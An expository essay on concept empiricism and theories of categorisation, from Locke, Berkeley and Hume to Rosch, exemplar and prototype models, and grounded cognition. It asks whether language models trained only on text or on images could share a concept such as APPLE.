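# Do concepts of everyday objects rest on experience, and could a machine trained on words or numbers share them?

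## What it is to have a concept, and what "resting on experience" can mean

A concept is a part of a thought. The thought that apples float contains the concept of an apple and the concept of floating, and the thought that apples are expensive also contains the concept of an apple. Philosophers and psychologists write the concept in capitals, APPLE, to distinguish it from the fruit and from the English word. They have argued since antiquity over how people acquire concepts. One old answer is that concepts come from experience, so that people form a general idea of apples by seeing, holding, biting and smelling them. John Locke and David Hume defended versions of this answer, and some psychologists and philosophers still do. The argument now extends to language models, which learn from text and have never encountered an apple.

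An ordinary adult can use the concept APPLE in many ways. They can recognise an apple by sight in a bowl of fruit or by smell in a dark cellar, and they can work out whether a quince or a crab apple counts as one. They expect an uncut apple to have seeds inside, they understand "rotten apple" the first time they hear the phrase, and they can plan to eat an apple at four o'clock. They can also talk about apples they will never meet, such as the crop of a medieval orchard.

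### The work that concepts do

Theorists use concepts to explain abilities like these, and Greenberg, in *Concept Empiricisms, Ancient and Modern*, lists four roles for them. First, concepts give thoughts their subject matter. APPLE is what makes the thought that apples float a thought about apples, and what a concept is about is what philosophers call its content. Second, concepts combine, so a person who has ROTTEN and APPLE can form ROTTEN APPLE, and a finite mind can keep producing new thoughts. Third, they support inference. Someone who believes that the thing in the bowl is an apple, and that apples have seeds, can conclude that the thing in the bowl has seeds, because the same concept occurs in both beliefs. Fourth, they let people sort things into categories, where a category is the set of things a concept applies to.

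According to Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, many theorists require that concepts recombine freely. Anyone who can think that the worm is in the apple must also be able to think the absurd thought that the apple is in the worm. A device that lights a lamp whenever an apple passes on a conveyor belt may sort fruit very well, but it cannot do this kind of recombining.

The things a person sorts under a concept can also differ from the things the concept is about. Suppose a guest picks up a wax apple, thinks "apple" and bites. The guest has made a mistake, which is possible only because APPLE is about apples and not about everything that prompts people to use it. Shea therefore keeps the word "concept" for the mental representation and uses "conception" for the information a person stores with it, such as that apples are sweet or keep well in straw. Conceptions vary between people and from one occasion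 to the next. A cook and a botanist with different conceptions of apples can still really disagree about them, because both are thinking about the same fruit.

Someone whose conception of a thing is wrong enough may not have the concept at all. Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, imagines a person who learned the word "apple" in the normal way, from apples and from other speakers, but who thinks that apples are brown and starchy and grow underground, and who cannot tell them from potatoes. If having a concept depended only on causal history, this person would have the concept APPLE, but Khalidi thinks most people would hesitate to say so. He concludes that history and present abilities both count, and that no firm rule fixes how to weigh them.

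Philosophers and psychologists also rank these jobs differently. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to revive the idea that people think in an inner language, cared about aboutness and combination and played down sorting, while most experiments on concepts have studied sorting. Jesse Prinz, a leading modern defender of the view that concepts come from perception, gave a longer list of seven requirements in his doctoral dissertation, *Perceptual Cognition* (1997). One is publicity, which means that different people must be able to have the same concept. This requirement matters most when we ask whether a person and a machine can share a concept.

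The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* sets out three main views of what a concept is: a representation in the mind, an ability (such as telling apples from other things and drawing conclusions about them), or an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word. Cognitive scientists mostly take concepts to be representations. The choice affects how we could tell whether a machine has the concept APPLE. If APPLE is an ability, a machine that can do everything a person can do with APPLE has the concept, however it works inside. If APPLE is a representation, we would have to examine the machine's internal workings to find out.

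### What a representation is about, and the format that carries it

A map and a sentence can both represent the fact that Gothenburg is north of Copenhagen. Greenberg uses this example to distinguish content, which is what a representation represents, from the vehicle that represents it. The map and the sentence have the same content but different formats. Distance on the map stands for distance on the ground, but the length of the sentence does not represent distance.

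Mental representations of apples might differ in the same way. One person's APPLE could consist of traces stored in the codes the brain uses for seeing, tasting and gripping. Another's could be a symbol that works like a word and belongs to none of the senses, which psychologists call an amodal representation. Both could be about the same fruit. So an experiment showing that people know apples are red and round reveals something about their conceptions of apples, but very little about the format in which they hold them.

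### Four claims in one phrase

Concept empiricism is the view that all concepts derive from perceptual experience. It concerns thought, and it leaves open how people justify their beliefs. Mc Kay, in *La nouvelle vague de l'empirisme conceptuel*, defines it as the view that the acquisition, structure and content of concepts all depend essentially on information available through the senses. That definition ties several dependences together, and they need separating. "The concept APPLE rests on experience" can mean any of these:

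- Acquisition: people come to have APPLE by meeting apples. For things that people can perceive this is often plainly so, as *Observational Concepts* (2020) remarks, since people perceive and handle them.
- Content: APPLE is about apples, and not about pears or nothing at all, because of how it relates to perceptual experience.
- Format: people think about apples in the same codes that they use for perceiving them.
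- Possession: nobody can have APPLE without having undergone certain experiences.

The acquisition claim is true of a child who learns about apples in an orchard by climbing, picking and eating. But the format claim may still be false, because the child may store what she learned as an amodal symbol. Greenberg reads Aristotle as holding a view close to this, in which concepts take their content from perception but thought has a format of its own.

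Fodor's theory separates content from format in another way. According to *The Proxytype Theory of Concepts* (2012), Fodor held, to a first approximation, that a word-like mental symbol means *dog* because dogs reliably cause it to occur. On this account, APPLE would get its content from a causal link with apples. In people that link usually depends on sight and touch, but the symbol itself need not look, feel or taste like anything.

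The format claim can also be true where the acquisition claim is false. An infant born with a visual template for round, red, hand-sized food would have a representation in a visual code that it did not get by looking at anything. Modern empiricists such as Prinz can accept this example, because they allow innate representations as long as these are perceptual. Whether concepts are innate is therefore a different question from whether they are sensory. Laurence and Margolis (2024) argue in *The Building Blocks of Thought* that many participants in the dispute about innateness have misunderstood it, and they take its subject to be the psychological structures that account for how people acquire concepts. Someone who posits rich innate structures can still grant that children learn about apples from apples.

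The possession claim is the most demanding of the four because it covers every possible thinker. Suppose a child in the far north two centuries ago, who has never seen an apple, hears about this sweet, crisp tree fruit from a sailor and later wonders whether apples would survive the voyage. If that child is thinking about apples, the possession claim is false in its simplest form, even if most people learn about apples by eating them. Similarly, suppose the software of a robot that has handled ten thousand apples is copied into a new machine. The new machine then has everything the old one had stored, without having encountered anything itself.

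A defender of the possession claim also has to say whether it concerns past or present capacities. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) distinguishes the thesis that a thinker must once have had the capacity to sense from the thesis that the thinker must have it now. The first is easier to defend, because an adult who loses sight and smell at fifty goes on thinking about apples. Chalmers also distinguishes causal grounding, in which sensing helped to produce the concept, from constitutive grounding, in which something sensory is part of what the concept is. The sentence "symbols need grounding in perception" can mean either, and evidence for a causal link does not establish a constitutive one.

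### Two meanings of "experience", and why they matter for a camera

The word "experience" can mean information that arrives through the senses, or it can mean conscious episodes, such as the way a sour apple tastes to the person eating it. The two go together in everyday human life, so people rarely need to say which they mean, but either can occur without the other. In unconscious perception, information comes in without any conscious episode, while a person picturing something with their eyes shut may have a vivid conscious episode with no visual information coming in. Chalmers adds that the ordinary idea of sensing also involves an analogue or picture-like format, which he observes that digital sensors lack.

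A camera that takes a small colour picture of an apple, 224 pixels by 224, produces 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If experience means sensory information, a machine that learns from such numbers has at least part of what an empiricist requires. Modern empiricists have little reason to object, because they do not build concepts out of conscious images. For Prinz, according to Greenberg, a sense is any dedicated system that responds to its own kind of input, as sight does to light. But if experience means conscious episodes, the question is whether the machine is conscious, and we could not tell that from the numbers, even with a better camera. Chalmers calls it far from obvious that models that take in images have sensory experience.

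The informational meaning makes it hard to exclude text, which is also information that arrives from outside. Chalmers points out that if a sense is simply an input system, a language model already has one. An empiricist who counts camera images as experience but not text must explain the difference. A reasonable answer is that pixel values depend on the apple itself, so a bruise changes them, whereas a sentence about an apple depends on what somebody chose to write. But this is a difference in directness, which comes in degrees, since a photograph also depends on where somebody chose to stand.

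### Five learners

Five kinds of learner illustrate these distinctions. They differ in what information they get from apples themselves and what they get through other people's words.

| Learner | What reaches it from apples | What reaches it through language | Conscious episodes with apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted adult | Look, feel, taste, smell, crunch | A lifetime of talk and reading | Yes |
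| Adult born blind | Feel, taste, smell, crunch | The same, including talk of colour | Yes, none of them visual |
| Text-only model | Nothing directly | More text than anyone could read | Disputed |
| Vision-language model | Pixel values from photographs | Text, some of it paired with images | Disputed |
| Robot | Camera, touch and joint readings, many of them results of its own movements | Depends on the design | Disputed |

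An adult born blind can still bite an apple, feel its weight and smell it going off, while a text-only model has no senses at all. The parallel writers sometimes draw between the two, based on their shared lack of sight, is therefore limited. Studying people born blind can show how much of APPLE, or of a concept such as RED, depends on sight alone.

### How a text-only model turns words into numbers

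A text-only model starts from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, often thousands long. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* presents such a vector as a position in a space of many dimensions. The numbers are random when training begins, so "apple" is no closer to "pear" than to "gearbox".

Training consists of guessing the next token. The model takes a stretch of text, looks up the vectors of its tokens and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, in which each token's vector changes in the light of the tokens before it. Out of this comes one vector, *h*, which sums up the text so far. The model then gives every token *w* in its vocabulary a score, by multiplying *h* with an output vector *u*<sub>w</sub> for that token, entry by entry, and adding up the products. A standard formula converts the scores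 into probabilities:

p(*w*) = exp(*h* · *u*<sub>w</sub>) / Σ<sub>v</sub> exp(*h* · *u*<sub>v</sub>)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. In an example from *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024), the model is given the words "Thanks for all the" and assigns a probability to "fish" and to every other possible continuation.

The training program then checks the prediction against the token that came next in the text and assigns a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the text reads "She bit into the crisp red apple" and the model gave "apple" a probability of 0.10. The penalty is 2.30. The program works out how each number in the model contributed to the penalty and adjusts them all slightly to lower it, including the word vectors. If "apple" now gets 0.12, the penalty falls to 2.12. In practice,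 the program averages the errors over a batch of examples before each adjustment. Wollowski (2024), in *Large Language Models*, explains that this keeps the numbers from changing erratically. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, call this stage pretraining, and it uses an enormous body of text. To write, the finished model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

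The model learns that "apple" and "pear" are similar from the contexts they share, without being given that fact. Both words follow phrases such as "She peeled the", "a slice of" and "the orchard's best". Each time, training pushes their output vectors towards much the same *h*, so the two end up pointing in similar directions. Researchers usually measure this by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Linguists had the underlying idea long before such models existed. They called it the distributional hypothesis, which in Shea's summary is that the company a word keeps can pick out its meaning.

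The vector in the table is only the starting point for processing. By the later layers, "apple" in "apple tree" has a different vector from "apple" in "the apple of her eye", so no single list of numbers is obviously the model's APPLE. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, said in Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* that she wants to find something inside the network that represents "apple", and that it must play a causal role, connecting only certain inputs to only certain outputs. A vector does not meet that standard merely by lying close to the one for "pear".

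## The view that a concept is built from many similar encounters

A person who grows up with apples meets thousands of them, all slightly different, and ends up with one concept that covers them all. A natural explanation is that the concept keeps what recurs across these encounters. George Berkeley used apples as an example in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). He argued that people notice that a certain colour, taste, smell, shape and firmness go together, and come to count the collection as one thing, which they call "apple". Philosophers of the time called these elements "ideas", a word they used for anything a person perceives, remembers or imagines.

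The collection explains how the mind represents a single apple as one thing. It is harder to explain how the collection comes to stand for apples in general, and the classic accounts differ on this.

### General ideas by subtraction

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), held that people make general ideas by leaving things out. A small child's first ideas are of individuals, such as her nurse and her mother, and she uses the names "nurse" and "mamma" only for them. Later she notices that many other people resemble them in shape and several other qualities, so she forms an idea of what they all share and names it "man". Locke stressed that she adds nothing to her ideas of Peter and James, Mary and Jane, but only drops what is peculiar to each. She can form wider ideas by repeating the step. If she leaves out the human shape and keeps the idea of a living body that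 senses and moves itself, she gets ANIMAL.

With apples, the child would drop the bruise on one and the yellow streak on another, and keep the idea of something roundish, firm, juicy and good to eat. On this account, a general idea always contains less than the ideas it came from and is part of each of them.

A concept built this way also belongs to one person. Locke described a child who has noticed only the bright yellow of gold, and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail "gold". A better observer adds to the idea that gold is heavy, and others add that it melts and that a smith can hammer it thin. They all use the same word, but Locke thought that each could apply it only to his own idea. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that different people can have the same concept. If small differences in what people have noticed produce different concepts, a cook and a botanist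 do not share APPLE, and there is little point in asking whether a machine could share it with them.

### What words cannot supply

For Locke, the process starts from simple ideas, such as a particular taste or colour, which have no parts. An apple gives us several of these at once. David Hume remarked in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that the colour, taste and smell of an apple are united, yet anyone can tell them apart.

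A definition explains a word using other words that stand for parts of its meaning. Locke concluded that no definition can convey a simple idea, because a simple idea has no parts. He challenged anyone who disagreed to find words that would give him the taste of a pineapple. Comparisons with familiar tastes might bring a hearer closer, but they would only revive ideas the hearer already had. Locke also told of a studious blind man who tried to understand colours through books and friends, and who boasted that he now knew what "scarlet" meant. The man said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Hume made the same claim about pineapple, and held that people born blind or deaf lack the corresponding ideas as well as the sensations.

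Locke thought words were much better at conveying complex ideas, which combine simple ones, than at conveying the simple ideas themselves. A blind man can learn from words what a statue is, because touch has taught him about shape, but he cannot learn what a picture is. Someone who knows all the colours but has never seen a rainbow could learn what one is from a good description of its shape, its size and the order of its bands. So Locke could allow that the child in the far north who hears about apples from a sailor has the concept APPLE. She knows round, red, sweet and crisp from other things and can combine them from the sailor's description, though she would lack the flavour peculiar to apples.

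A text-only model is worse off than she is, because it has received none of the simple ideas that the words in a description stand for. By Locke's rule, more text cannot help, since words can only call up ideas the hearer already has. He thought people who learn words before the ideas they stand for sometimes talk like parrots.

An anecdote and a challenge are weak evidence for such a general rule. They make it very plausible that no description produces the experience of tasting pineapple, but they do not show that someone who has never tasted it cannot think about its taste. Someone who buys a pineapple to find out what it tastes like is already thinking about its taste. Locke did not separate thinking about a taste from having experienced it, because he took the meaning of a word to be the idea in the speaker's mind, and the idea of a taste to be something like a faint repetition of the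 taste. Anyone who distinguishes what a concept is about from the format that carries it needs a further argument to accept the rule. Studies of how people born blind understand colour words bear directly on this question.

Hume himself described an exception to his general rule, in which a man has seen every colour except one shade of blue. If all the other blues are laid out from darkest to lightest, the man will notice a gap where the missing shade belongs. Hume thought that most people would agree that the man could then form an idea of that shade without ever having seen it, but he considered the case too singular to justify changing the rule. The case suggests that similarities among ideas can sometimes substitute for an experience, because the neighbouring shades determine where the missing one belongs. Such similarities would help a learner who had never seen any colour less, since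 the man had seen all the neighbouring shades.

### An apple of no particular colour

Berkeley accepted that experience supplies collections of qualities but denied that we could make them general by leaving some qualities out. He attacked a passage in which Locke said that the general idea of a triangle takes some skill to form, because it must be neither equilateral nor scalene nor any other particular sort, "but all and none of these at once". Berkeley asked his readers to look for such an idea in their own thoughts, and said he could not find one in his. Any man he imagined, he wrote, had to be white, black or tawny, and tall, short or middle-sized. Similarly, it seems impossible to picture an apple that is neither red nor green nor any other colour, or one that is all those colours at once.

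Berkeley also thought the doctrine made learning to talk implausibly hard. Locke had admitted that abstract ideas are difficult for children, yet small children talk about sugar-plums and rattles. Berkeley found it hard to believe that they first pieced together "numberless inconsistencies" to do so.

Berkeley proposed instead that an idea can be particular in itself and general in its use. A geometer showing how to cut a line in half might draw one black line, an inch long. That line stands for all lines, so whatever the geometer proves of it holds for the others. A proof about one triangle might depend on something peculiar to that triangle, but Berkeley replied that we can check whether it does. Someone proving that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles might have in mind a right-angled triangle with two equal sides. The proof uses neither the right angle nor the equal sides,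 so it also holds for triangles without them. In a bracketed addition to the text, Berkeley granted that a person can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to the rest.

That concession brings Berkeley closer to Locke than his tone suggests, because Locke's account of general ideas mostly requires that people can ignore the differences between particulars. Berkeley's remaining objection concerns format. A picture of an apple has to show some colour, but a description can leave colour out, as can a spreadsheet row with a blank colour cell. His argument is therefore a strong objection to the theory that general concepts are mental pictures, but it hardly weakens the theory that experience produces them in some other format.

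Hume, in *Of abstract ideas*, called Berkeley's proposal one of the most valuable discoveries of recent years and added a mechanism. When people notice a resemblance among things they often meet, they give them all the same name. Hearing the name later revives a detailed idea of one of these things, along with a habit of recalling the others when needed. Until then, the others are present only "in power". For example, someone hears "triangle", pictures an equilateral one, and says that the three angles of a triangle are equal to each other. The person then thinks of triangles of other shapes and sees that the claim is false. In the same way, someone who hears "apple" may picture a red one, but if a companion says that all apples are red, a Granny Smith soon comes to mind.

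On this account, habit determines which concept an image stands for. Hume observed that one image, an equilateral triangle an inch high, can serve for "figure", "regular figure" and "triangle" without causing mistakes, because each word excites a different habit of recall. An image of a red apple could likewise serve for APPLE, FRUIT and SNACK. Hume also noted that people seldom spell out all the simple ideas behind words such as "government" and "negotiation". Yet if someone says that in war the weaker side always resorts to conquest, when the right word was "negotiation", listeners notice the mistake at once because they have formed habits of using these words. Hume still held that such habits rest on ideas copied from experience, but the example shows that he was prepared to explain much of competent thinking by learned associations between words.

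### Overlap without a common core

Locke's procedure works only if all the things that share a name have something in common. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), doubted that they always do. He used games as an example. Board games and card games share many features, but ball games lack some of them. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not compete with anyone. Games form a network of overlapping similarities, which Wittgenstein called "family resemblances" because members of a family share build, features and gait in different combinations. He compared the concept to a thread whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres, none of which runs its whole length.

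Wittgenstein also returned to Berkeley's difficulty about triangles, using leaves instead. If a person who learns the word "leaf" from several leaves acquires a picture of what they have in common, it is unclear what shape that picture would show. Wittgenstein answered that it could be a schematic drawing, provided that people use it as a schema and not as a picture of one particular leaf. He saw no defect in a concept with blurred edges, since people can use an instruction such as "Stand roughly there."

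In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested these suggestions in experiments. She began with typicality, asking people to rate how good an example of a category each member was, from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). In a 1973 study, apple averaged 1.3 as an example of a fruit and olive averaged 6.2. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975), 209 students rated between 50 and 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, birds, tools and furniture. The ratings matter because they predict how people behave in other tasks. Rosch had already found that people confirmed sentences of the form "An apple is a fruit" faster when the member was more typical.

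Rosch then asked what a category name brings to mind. Her participants saw two words or two pictures and judged as fast as they could whether both belonged to the same category. In some trials they heard the category name two seconds before the pair appeared. If the name helps only when it comes first, the person must have used it to prepare something before seeing the pair. For colours, hearing "red" in advance sped up responses to pairs of good examples of red and slowed responses to pairs of poor examples. Rosch found a very similar effect for everyday categories when the two items in a pair were identical. The effect disappeared when participants only had to judge whether the items looked the same. At the two-second interval she found no sign that people prepared differently for words and for pictures, though a later experiment with shorter intervals gave some evidence that they did.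 Her results therefore show that typical members shape what people prepare when they hear "fruit", but not whether that preparation is pictorial.

To explain where typicality comes from, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had 400 students list the attributes of everyday things, using twenty items from each of six categories. For each item, twenty students had a minute and a half to write down what they could. The researchers then scored each attribute by how many members of the category had it, so an attribute shared by fifteen of the twenty fruits scored 15. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' scores, so fruits with widely shared attributes scored highest.

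These scores tracked typicality closely. For fruit the rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Across the six categories it ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Rosch and Mervis worried that their scoring assumed too much, since going from one fruit to two might matter more than going from eighteen to nineteen. They repeated the analysis with the logarithms of the scores and got a correlation of 0.88 for fruit. The five most typical fruits (orange, apple, banana, peach and pear) shared sixteen attributes, while the five least typical (pomegranate, date, coconut, tomato and olive) shared none.

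This pattern may explain why people feel sure that all fruits share some essence. Rosch and Mervis noted that participants and audiences often insisted on this, even when every attribute they proposed had a counterexample. A person who thinks of oranges and apples when they hear the word "fruit" will find plenty in common between them.

Typical members also overlap less with other categories. Another 400 students named three categories for each item, and the more typical a fruit was, the more "fruit" dominated their answers (a correlation of 0.71). In a separate study, fifteen people rated how similar the fruits were to one another, and a statistical method used their ratings to place the fruits in a space. The higher a fruit's family resemblance score, the closer it lay to the middle (a correlation of 0.92).

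All of this concerns FRUIT, and APPLE might work differently. Rosch and Mervis distinguished broad categories such as furniture from "basic level" ones such as chair, the level at which children first name things. For six basic-level categories, including chairs, cars and lamps, they used fifteen pictures of each instead of words. The members now had many more attributes in common, but people still judged some pictures better examples than others, and the number of attributes a picture shared with the rest again predicted its rating. The last two experiments used invented categories of letter strings. Here too, strings that shared more letters with others in their category were easier to learn and got higher typicality ratings. Reading letters is still a form of experience, but the result suggests that typicality arises wherever members overlap unevenly, whatever sense or code the features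 come through.

### Members that people waver over

If concepts have blurred edges, people should hesitate over some cases. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, asked thirty college students 540 questions, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and repeated them in a second session. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. About items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, James Hampton found a similar continuum in 1979. His participants only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, and only just excluded sponges from the first category and tomatoes from the second.

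McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, to which things can belong by degrees. Their stronger evidence is that students changed their answers between sessions. Disagreement between students could mean only that each had a sharp boundary in a different place. A changed answer suggests that the student has either no sharp boundary or one that moves, but there are other possible explanations. Someone asked whether an olive is a fruit may think of botany one day and fruit salad the next, and apply a fairly definite standard each time. A person may also hesitate out of ignorance, for example if he or she does not know whether rhubarb is a stem or a fruit.

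### From stored apples to a probability

Two families of theory grew out of this work. In prototype theories, a person stores a summary of what apples are typically like and compares new objects with it. In exemplar theories, the person stores memories of particular apples and compares new objects with all of them. This is close to Hume's view that a name is backed by many cases a person can recall. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an influential exemplar model in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky later developed it into the form described below.

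The model treats every object as a point in a space whose dimensions are features. The similarity between a new object *x* and a stored case *e* depends on the distance *d* between them:

similarity(*x*, *e*) = exp(−*c* · *d*)

Similarity is 1 when the two coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number *c* sets how steeply it falls. The probability that a person answers "apple" is the summed similarity to stored apples, divided by the summed similarity to all stored cases:

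P("apple") = Σ<sub>apples</sub> similarity / Σ<sub>all cases</sub> similarity

Suppose someone has encountered only three apples and three pears, and remembers how round and how sweet each was on a scale from 0 to 1. A new fruit has roundness 0.7 and sweetness 0.5. Distance is the sum of the differences on the two features, and *c* is 5. The first apple differs from the new fruit by 0.2 in roundness and 0.2 in sweetness, so its distance is 0.4 and its similarity is exp(−2), or about 0.135. These invented figures give the following results.

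| Stored case | Roundness | Sweetness | Distance | Similarity | Similarity without roundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.135 | 0.368 |
| Apple | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.607 | 1.000 |
| Apple | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.105 | 0.368 |
| Pear | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.135 | 0.607 |
| Pear | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.223 | 0.607 |
| Pear | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.135 | 1.000 |

The apples contribute 0.847 and the pears 0.494, so the probability of "apple" is 0.847 / 1.341, or about 0.63. Most of the apples' contribution comes from the one apple that closely resembles the new fruit. With *c* = 20, only near neighbours count, and the probability rises to 0.98.

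If the learner knew only how sweet each fruit was, and not how round, the apples would contribute 1.736 and the pears 2.213, and the probability of "apple" would fall to about 0.44. The learner would have the same six memories but would lack the feature that separated the two kinds. How much a missing feature matters depends on how well the learner can distinguish the kinds using the remaining ones. A person born blind cannot experience colour but can still feel that something is round.

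The example also shows how exemplars differ from prototypes. If the learner stored only averages, it would represent the apples as the point (0.88, 0.5) and the pears as (0.4, 0.5). With both features, the same formula then gives 0.64, almost the same answer as before. Without roundness it gives exactly 0.5, because the two kinds have the same average sweetness. The exemplar model still favours "pear" in that case, because it keeps information that the averages lose: the pears' sweetness values cluster more tightly around that of the new fruit.

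The formula gives the same probability whether the 0.9 for roundness comes from a child's grip, a camera or a column in a grower's table. So the model alone does not support the claim that concepts need the senses. It describes how a learner could form a category from many similar cases, and a defender of concept empiricism has to add that in people the features are perceptual. But a learner given a table relies on somebody having already chosen to record roundness and sweetness and measured them, whereas a child in an orchard has to find out which differences between fruits matter.

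### Odd numbers and wax apples

People judge some examples to be more typical than others even when a concept has an exact definition, which may weaken typicality as evidence of how concepts are built. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman asked people to rate how good an example of an odd number various odd numbers were. A whole number is odd if dividing it by two leaves a remainder, so 447 is as odd as 3. People still rated 3 as the better example, and they were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to the category. Even people who had said that a number is either odd or not went on to grade them.

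Graded ratings therefore do not show that a concept has a graded structure. ODD NUMBER has an exact definition that most adults know, yet people still rate some odd numbers as more typical than others, perhaps because small numbers are familiar and easy to check. This does not refute Rosch and Mervis's correlations, but it weakens the case for basing a theory of what FRUIT is on them. The evidence from borderline cases is harder to dismiss, because nobody who understands the definition of an odd number is unsure whether 447 is odd.

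Classifying by similarity also gives the wrong answer in some cases where people feel sure. A good wax apple looks more like most stored examples of apples than a withered crab apple does, yet people who learn that it is wax stop calling it an apple. A model that also recorded flavour and seeds would exclude the wax apple, but this would not explain why people give the seeds more weight than the shape. Hampton, in *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories*, contrasts prototype and exemplar models with accounts in which people classify by something more like a rule or a theory. Lance Rips, whom Hampton places on the side of rules and theories, asked people in 1989 about a round object midway in size between a large coin and a small pizza. They tended to find it more similar to the coin but more likely to be a pizza, because they knew that coins come in fixed sizes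 and that a cook can make a pizza any size.

### Pet fish and striped apples

Combining concepts raises a different difficulty. Someone who has PET and FISH can understand "pet fish" at once. A guppy is a very good example of a pet fish, but most people would name a dog as a typical pet and something like a trout as a typical fish. If the two concepts are prototypes, we would naturally expect a typical pet fish to be both a typical pet and a typical fish.

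Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith made this objection precise in *On the Adequacy of Prototype Theory as a Theory of Concepts* (1981). Theorists who treated categories as fuzzy sets had a standard rule for combining them, by which a thing belongs to "A and B" to the lesser of the degrees to which it belongs to A and to B. Suppose a picture of a striped apple counts as an apple to degree 0.3, because apples seldom look like that, and as a striped thing to degree 0.9. Under the rule, it is a striped apple only to degree 0.3, yet it is an excellent example of a striped apple, and a much better example of that than of an apple. Changing the numbers can't fix this, because the lesser of two degrees is never higher than either. The rule also fails for contradictions. Something that is an apple to degree 0.5 is a non-apple to degree 0.5, so the rule counts it as an apple that is not an apple to degree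 0.5, though nothing can be that to any degree.

The argument refutes one rule for combining prototypes but doesn't rule out better ones. Smith, Osherson, Lance Rips and Margaret Keane offered a replacement in *Combining Prototypes* (1988). Their prototype is a structured list of attributes, which for APPLE include colour, shape and texture. Each attribute has a weight that reflects how useful it is in telling apples from other things, and a set of votes spread over its possible values. In "red apple", the adjective selects the colour attribute, shifts all its votes to red and raises its weight. Shape and texture stay as they were.

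An invented example shows how this avoids the earlier problem. Suppose APPLE has thirty colour votes, 25 for red and 5 for green, and colour has a weight of 1. A red apple has all thirty votes on red. The match score is the number of votes the two share minus the number that only one of them has, all multiplied by the weight. Against APPLE, the red apple scores 25 − 5 − 5 = 15. Adding "red" moves all thirty of the prototype's colour votes to red and, say, doubles the weight, so the same fruit scores 2 × 30 = 60 against RED APPLE. It is now a better example of a red apple than of an apple, which the fuzzy-set rule did not allow. A brown apple's score rises even more, from −60 against APPLE to 60 against BROWN APPLE. That fits the finding that typicality increases more when the adjective is unexpected. Stripes work the same way, provided the prototype has an attribute for surface pattern.

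The model handles adjectives that change one attribute, but many adjectives change more than one. Medin and Edward Shoben reported in 1988 that people find small spoons more typical than large ones, but find large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. "Wooden" names a material, but it also changes the expected size because people know what cooks do with wooden spoons. "Pet fish" is harder to handle because PET is not a value of any single attribute of FISH. It affects size, colour, diet and where the animal lives, and a person needs to know about bowls and living rooms to see how. An exemplar theorist can say that people remember goldfish in bowls and consult those memories. That helps with familiar combinations but not with new ones, such as an apple inside a worm, which people understand without ever having come across one.

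Osherson and Smith themselves suggested that a concept might have two parts. A core would settle what the concept applies to and how it combines with others, and an identification procedure, which may well consist of prototypes or exemplars, would let people recognise instances quickly. ODD NUMBER fits this division, with its definition as the core and the familiarity of 3 as part of the procedure. The core of APPLE is much harder to state, since few people who can pick out apples know any botany. If APPLE does have a core, memories of how past apples looked, felt and tasted would explain how people recognise the fruit, but something else would have to explain why their thoughts are about apples.

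## The view that thinking of an apple reuses perception and action

Prototype and exemplar models sort fruit equally well however the mind stores the features. Since the 1990s, a number of psychologists and philosophers have argued that people store what they know about apples in the systems they use to see, taste and grip them, and that thinking of an apple means running parts of those systems again. Psychologists call this family of theories grounded cognition. Its two fullest versions come from Prinz and the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou.

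### From a bite to a stored concept

Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, begins with a perceptual state, the pattern of active neurons in the brain's sensory and motor areas while someone is eating an apple. Attention selects part of this pattern. A person who attends to the apple's shape largely filters out its colour and position, and memory records which neurons responded to the shape. Barsalou calls this record a perceptual symbol. At the next bite the person may attend to the tartness or the crunch and store that too. Barsalou uses "perceptual" broadly, to include the sense of one's own movements and inner states such as hunger or the act of comparing two things.

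Records of the same thing join up in memory, arranged by place and time. The skin goes on the outside and the core in the middle, and the sound of the bite comes just after the pressure of the teeth. A second apple reminds the person of the first, and what they notice about it goes into the same arrangement, which Barsalou calls a frame. The person can use the frame to re-enact an apple when none is present. Barsalou calls each re-enactment a simulation, and he calls the frame and all the simulations it can produce a simulator. In his theory, the simulator is the concept APPLE. It might simulate a green apple in a lunch box today and a heap of bruised windfalls tomorrow, so a person can think of apples differently from day to day and still have one concept.

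*Implications of Grounded Cognition for Conceptual Processing Across Cultures* (Barsalou, 2023) describes how seeing, smelling, grasping, eating, tasting and hearing apples activates the brain areas for each, and how memories of these experiences accumulate into a concept that people draw on as needed. On this theory, a person recognises an apple when the simulator can produce a good enough simulation of the thing in view. The simulator also supplies what the person cannot see, such as the juice and the seeds.

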